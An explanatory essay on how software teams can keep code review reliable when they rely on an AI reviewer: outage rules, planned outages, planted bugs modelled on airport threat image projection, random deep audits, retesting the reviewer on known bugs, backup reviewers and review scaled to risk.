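### When the AI reviewer is down

A team can decide in advance whether to keep merging during an outage, stop merging, or merge only ordinary changes and send risky ones to a named person. Whichever it chooses, its software must distinguish a missing review from a clean one, or the rule will never take effect.

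Suppose a team submits 50 changes a day. Ten of them touch payments or logins, and those ten contain three serious bugs. The other 40 contain two. The AI reviewer catches 60% of serious bugs and nobody else reads the changes closely, so two of the five get through on an ordinary day. One morning the reviewer goes down until the next day.

If merging continues, all five bugs go live. If merging stops, none do, but 50 changes wait, including any urgent fix for a problem already hurting customers. Under the third rule, a named engineer spends half an hour on each risky change and catches half the bugs in those changes, while the other 40 changes are merged unread. Under every rule, the AI reviewer checks the day's changes once it is working again.

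| Rule | Bugs live during the outage | Of these, in payment or login code | Bugs left after the AI catches up | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging continues | 5 | 3 | 2 | Customers are exposed for a day |
| Merging stops | 0 | 0 | 2 | 50 changes are late |
| Risky changes go to a named person | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | Five hours of an engineer's day |

The first two rules leave the same number of bugs in the end, so the choice between them depends on how much harm a bug can do in a day. A mistake on a help page can wait until tomorrow, but if a bug leaks customers' card details, finding it the next morning won't undo the leak. The third rule works well for code that handles card details, but only if the named person can still review that code unaided and has five hours free.

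The right response also depends on how long the outage lasts. Claude's outage in September 2025 lasted about half an hour, and this team would submit three changes in that time. The team could hold all changes for the first hour or two of an outage, then send the risky ones to the named person.

Nobody seems to have compared these rules in practice. After Claude went down again on 2 June 2026, the consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) advised companies to build fallbacks for AI features and to audit how much their developers depend on AI. It suggested that if developers' speed halves during an outage, the company's documentation and training may be weak. The slowdown may also just mean that the tool was very useful.

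### Google's planned outages

Chubby is a Google service that programs on many machines use to coordinate, for example to agree on which of them is in charge. *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering*, describes how the global version of Chubby failed so rarely that other teams built their services as if it never would. When it did fail, those services failed too, often in ways that users could see.

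Google set an availability target for Chubby and made sure the service didn't exceed it by much, because making Chubby even more reliable would have encouraged more teams to depend on it. If real failures hadn't brought availability below the target in a given quarter, engineers took Chubby down on purpose. For example, a target of 99.9% would allow about 130 minutes of downtime in a 90-day quarter. A team that had added an unreasonable dependency would discover the problem soon afterwards, in an outage that Google controlled.

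The chapter doesn't report how many failures this prevented, but the reasoning is persuasive. Google writes that "users build on the reality of what you offer", whatever you officially promise.

An engineering team could switch off its AI reviewer for a day in the same way. It would learn whether its merging software still works, whether the named person is available and how long unaided review takes. But a program that can't work without Chubby visibly breaks when Chubby goes down, whereas an engineer who can no longer find bugs can go on approving changes all day. People who know that the AI is off will probably also read more carefully than usual, so a planned outage tests whether they can still review code but not whether they do so on a normal day.

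The team could make the exercise safer and more informative by leaving the AI reviewer running but hiding its comments until people have finished their reviews. The team would then see which bugs people missed and could fix them before merging. Work would go more slowly that day. No team appears to have published results from doing this.

People have tried AI-free days for other reasons. No AI Fridays is a campaign for software teams to write code by hand once a week, mainly to protect their skills and enjoyment. The only participating company it names is htmx, whose chief executive made the day compulsory. The campaign encourages teams to keep using AI reviewers on their handwritten code, so it doesn't test whether they depend on those reviewers. No Sloptober (2026) ruled out AI code review, but it was a month-long personal challenge rather than a test of a team.

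The software company Atlassian has a more structured version, which its Teamwork Lab ran as an experiment. In *ai play pause days*, a team spends one working day using AI wherever it can and another without it, then discusses both to learn where AI helps. The team keeps its normal duties and meetings to make the test realistic. But a discussion can't reveal a bug that nobody noticed, so a team worried about its safeguard would also need to count the bugs people miss.

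### What airports learned from planting threats

Seeded faults (errors planted on purpose) can test people during normal work. Airports have long used a similar method called threat image projection. The system inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. When a security officer presses the button to report a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether it planted one. If it did, the officer checks the bag again without the fake image; otherwise, colleagues search the bag.

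Airports use the system partly to measure officers' performance and partly because people are more likely to miss things that are rare. An officer could work for years without seeing a real bomb, but will see plenty of planted fakes.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that scores on planted images reflect how well officers find real prohibited items. It analysed almost 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years, along with the results of 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers found 79% of those items. When an officer's score on planted images was one standard deviation higher, the odds of passing a covert test were about 1.5 times as high.

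Officers found a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that an officer would catch 90% of real threats. Some fakes are easier to spot because they look wrong. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 officers on 600 images. In almost one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to everything else in the bag or tray, which helped officers find it. They estimated that without these giveaways, the airport's miss rate would rise only slightly, from 11.7% to 12.8%.

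These studies show that planted threats can measure how well people search, but not that they make people search better. Laboratory experiments have tested directly whether they do. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. They found more of the real Ts, and false alarms stayed rare, when the researchers added 50 displays with a planted T and told the students afterwards where it was.

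A later experiment in that series had students look for both Ts and Os. Planting helped them more with the letter that the researchers planted more often. Eye tracking suggested that students looked more at shapes resembling that letter, rather than inspecting more of the display. For code review, this suggests that a team that plants only missing retry limits may get better at finding missing retry limits but improve little at finding other faults.

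The main objection, from Chen and Howe's *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016), is that time spent on planted cases may be better spent on a second reader. In their experiments, volunteers searched images for simulated tumours. Either two people checked each image, with a third settling disagreements, or one person checked it and used the time saved to look at planted cases, with reviewers checking the results. In the more realistic experiment, planting cases increased both the number of tumours found and the number of false alarms. The volunteers had become more willing to report a tumour, but not clearly better at telling one from normal tissue. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial.

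Reporting problems more readily could still be worthwhile in code review, where false alarms do less harm than in cancer screening. But 44% of the images Chen and Howe's volunteers saw contained a target once the planted cases were included, and no software team would want to plant enough problems to come close to that rate.

### Planting bugs in pull requests

Software testers have their own version, called defect seeding. Ministry of Testing's *Defect seeding* gives an example in which testers find 15 of 20 planted bugs, which suggests they find about 75% of real ones. If they also find 30 real bugs, the software probably had about 40, and about ten remain. The estimate depends on the planted bugs being about as hard to find as the real ones.

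Google routinely plants bugs to check its tests, a practice called mutation testing. A 2013 hackathon there produced a prototype (Petrovic, 2021). Software makes a small damaging edit to a code change and runs the tests. For example, it might reverse a condition so that a shop's checkout rejects full carts instead of empty ones. If no test fails, the tests have a gap. This is the closest precedent in everyday software work, but it doesn't check whether people reading the code would notice the bug.

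To test people, software could copy a real pull request, add a known bug and show it to the reviewer with a clean AI review. After the reviewer approves or objects, the software would reveal the bug, delete the copy and show the real change. That requires three safeguards:

- **Realistic faults.** The bug has to pass the automated tests, or a failed test will give it away. Of the past mistakes that Yin and colleagues suggest reusing, bugs that once escaped the team's own checks are especially suitable, but the engineer who fixed one may recognise it.
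- **Certain removal.** QATestLab's *What Is Software Bug Seeding?* warns that testers often forget to take planted bugs out, and advises planting them only on a separate branch, a parallel copy of the code. It would be safer still if the software made that branch impossible to merge, so that nobody had to remember anything.
- **Consent.** The airport officers knew that the system was monitoring them. Code authors need to agree too, because a colleague may briefly think that they wrote the planted bug.

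Planted bugs are also a poor way to judge individual engineers. Buser and colleagues found that it took roughly 100 planted images per officer to get even a rough ranking, and an average of 214 to reach the minimum standard they recommend for decisions that affect someone's job. An engineer who reviews five changes a day, with bugs planted at the airport's rate of 2.9%, would see only about 17 in six months and would need nearly three years to see 100.

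A team of 20 would review about 350 of these tests in six months, enough to estimate its overall catch rate to within about five percentage points. At half an hour per review, this would take each engineer about nine hours. The tests would also give engineers an incentive to read closely. But no software team appears to have published results from testing its human reviewers this way.

### Reading a random sample in depth

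A team can also look for real bugs that everyone missed. It randomly picks merged changes that had clean AI reviews and gives them to engineers who had no part in them, with enough time to read the surrounding code and run it. The share in which they find serious bugs estimates how often a clean review is wrong.

The engineers have to read many changes to get a good estimate because serious bugs are rare. If they read 50 changes and find two with a serious bug, the best estimate is 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 14%. Even if they find none in 50, the rate could still be about 6%. If they read 200 and find nine, the range narrows to roughly 2% to 8%. Reading 200 changes at an hour each would take one person more than a month. The engineers will also miss some bugs, so the true rate is probably higher than the measured rate.

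A small sample is therefore more useful for revealing a serious problem than for ruling one out. The team can make better use of its time by sampling more heavily from code where a missed bug would do the most harm, such as payment code. It should calculate the rate for that code separately, though, or the overall figure will look too high.

Random reading adds little incentive to check, but unlike planted bugs, it can uncover kinds of mistakes nobody had thought of. It also requires no deception and can't add a new bug to the product.

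*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes audits for a related setting, AI research that is increasingly done by AI. Its evidence that audits might be needed comes from open-source AI projects, where someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no detectable AI use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after adjusting for how much each contributor submitted. For "fleet operators", apparently developers running many agents, the rate was below 30%. These figures are a reason to check work that people no longer read, but they don't show how well an audit would work.

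### Retesting the AI reviewer on known bugs

Planted faults and random audits mostly test the people. A team can check for an unnoticed decline in the AI reviewer by regularly running it on old changes known to contain bugs.

Yang and colleagues recommend that teams build their own version of CRBugBench from their past bugs. For each bug, the team finds the earlier pull request that last changed the lines modified by the fix, and checks that it introduced the bug. The team then restores the code to its state before that pull request and deletes all later history so that the AI can't look up the fix. The remaining steps are the same as in CRBugBench.

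The team should also include some correct changes, because otherwise a reviewer that flagged everything would get a perfect score. It should keep adding recent bugs, in case the model has learned the old ones in training.

Claude Opus 5 cost $2.97 per review in CRBugBench, so a run of 100 bugs costs about $300, which is cheap enough to repeat every week and after every update. A fall in recall from 60% to 30% would be obvious. But two such runs can easily differ by ten percentage points by chance, so a small decline would be hard to detect without a much larger test.

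Faults that affect only some requests are even harder to detect. At its worst, Anthropic's routing fault in August 2025 affected only 16% of requests to one model, so a weekly test might have missed it. The test is better at catching changes that affect every review, such as a new instruction or a lower reasoning setting.

Retesting also matters when the AI improves. Yang and colleagues found that a newer model could catch more bugs overall but miss up to 8.9% that the older one had caught. Opus 5 was an exception, with few such losses. Engineers who have learned what the old model misses could overlook bugs that only the new one misses.

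Yang and colleagues' benchmark shows that this kind of test can distinguish strong reviewers from weak ones. No one has yet tested whether a team that runs one every week would notice a decline before its users do.

### A second reviewer from another provider

A second AI reviewer could take over during an outage or catch bugs that the first one misses, but the best choice for one job may be a bad choice for the other.

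During an outage, the simplest backup is the same model running on another company's servers, an option Thoughtworks suggests. The team's instructions should work as before, and the reviews should be similar. But the backup will miss the same kinds of problems, and it won't help if the fault is in the model itself.

A different company's model avoids that problem, but may still depend on the same cloud provider or login system. Both reviewers may also stop if the site that hosts the code goes down, although nobody can merge there then either. The team should trace what each reviewer depends on, then switch off the main reviewer to see whether the backup takes over. The backup may also slow down if many other customers switch to it at once.

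Thoughtworks is cautious about automatic switching between models because it adds complexity, and the team has to keep testing its system with each model. A set of known bugs would work for these tests. Waiting out a short outage takes less work than maintaining a backup model. A backup makes more sense for a team that can't pause merging or has nobody free to review risky changes.

The evidence that a second AI helps find more bugs is fairly weak. In CRBugBench, combining three GPT-5.6 Sol reviews raised recall from 49.0% to 53.6% on bugs that people had found only after merging the code, and a mix of models reached 52.8%. Both combinations cost more than three times as much as a single review, while asking GPT-5.6 Sol for a more comprehensive list raised recall by a similar amount at no extra cost.

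Adding human reviewers made a bigger difference. Opus 5 alone caught 71.9% of all the public bugs, and together with the original human reviewers it caught 82.1%. Compared with AI reviewers, people were relatively good at noticing hard-to-maintain code and relatively bad at catching severe bugs and reliability problems. A team that wants a second reviewer with different blind spots may be able to use one of its own engineers.

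### Matching human review to risk

Engineers can't read every change, so a team has to decide which ones most need human review. On an ordinary day in the outage example, the AI reviewer misses 1.2 serious bugs in the ten risky changes and 0.8 in the other 40. An engineer who spends five hours reading the ten risky changes and catches half of the missed bugs stops 0.6 bugs. Spending the same five hours on ten of the other changes would stop only 0.1.

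Risk depends on how much harm a bug could do and how likely the AI is to miss it. A bug in a one-line edit to a login check could do a lot of harm, and the AI is more likely to miss a bug in a long change that mixes code, tests and settings. Yang and colleagues recommend a cheap AI review for small, simple changes, and a stronger model plus careful human review for large, mixed ones. They think AI could review without human supervision only when a change is narrow and a mistake would do little harm. They also suggest splitting up unrelated changes, which makes review easier for both people and AI.

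Reviewers already look more closely at agents' security-related changes without being told to. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that agents' pull requests that affected security drew more than twice as many review comments as their other pull requests, took longer to review, and were merged less often. The security-related changes were larger and more complex, but that didn't fully explain the difference. The study doesn't show how many bugs the extra review caught.

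A formal rule can also settle who is responsible. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 119 of 200 reviewers wanted conditions such as a clear human owner, a human explanation of the change or disclosure of AI use before they would review AI-written code. A named owner who has to explain the change can't easily assume that somebody else has read it. Amazon reportedly applied a similar idea by requiring senior approval for AI-assisted changes. But a senior engineer with 40 approvals waiting may start to skim too, so the rule has to cover no more changes than that person can read properly.

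The main objection is that the sorting will sometimes be wrong. The one-line change at Anthropic that would have broken its login checks looked routine. If an AI does the sorting, it may label a change as safe for the same reason the AI reviewer misses the bug in it. The team can limit this by always treating certain files as risky, however small the edit, and by including changes labeled low-risk in its random audits.

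### Which measures have evidence behind them

No one has run a trial comparing the bugs that escaped in software teams that adopted one of these measures with those in teams that didn't. Even so, the evidence varies a great deal from one measure to another.

| Measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Planted faults | Strong airport evidence that they measure detection; mixed laboratory evidence that they improve it |
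| Retesting on known bugs | A large benchmark shows that the method can compare reviewers; no test of whether it catches decline |
| Second AI reviewer | Small gains in bugs found; its use as a backup is only recommended |
| Review scaled to risk | Good evidence that AI misses more bugs in complex changes; no test of a formal rule |
| Planned outages | Google's experience with Chubby, without published counts |
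| Random deep review | Sound statistics, but no published trial |
| Rules for an outage | Recommended only |
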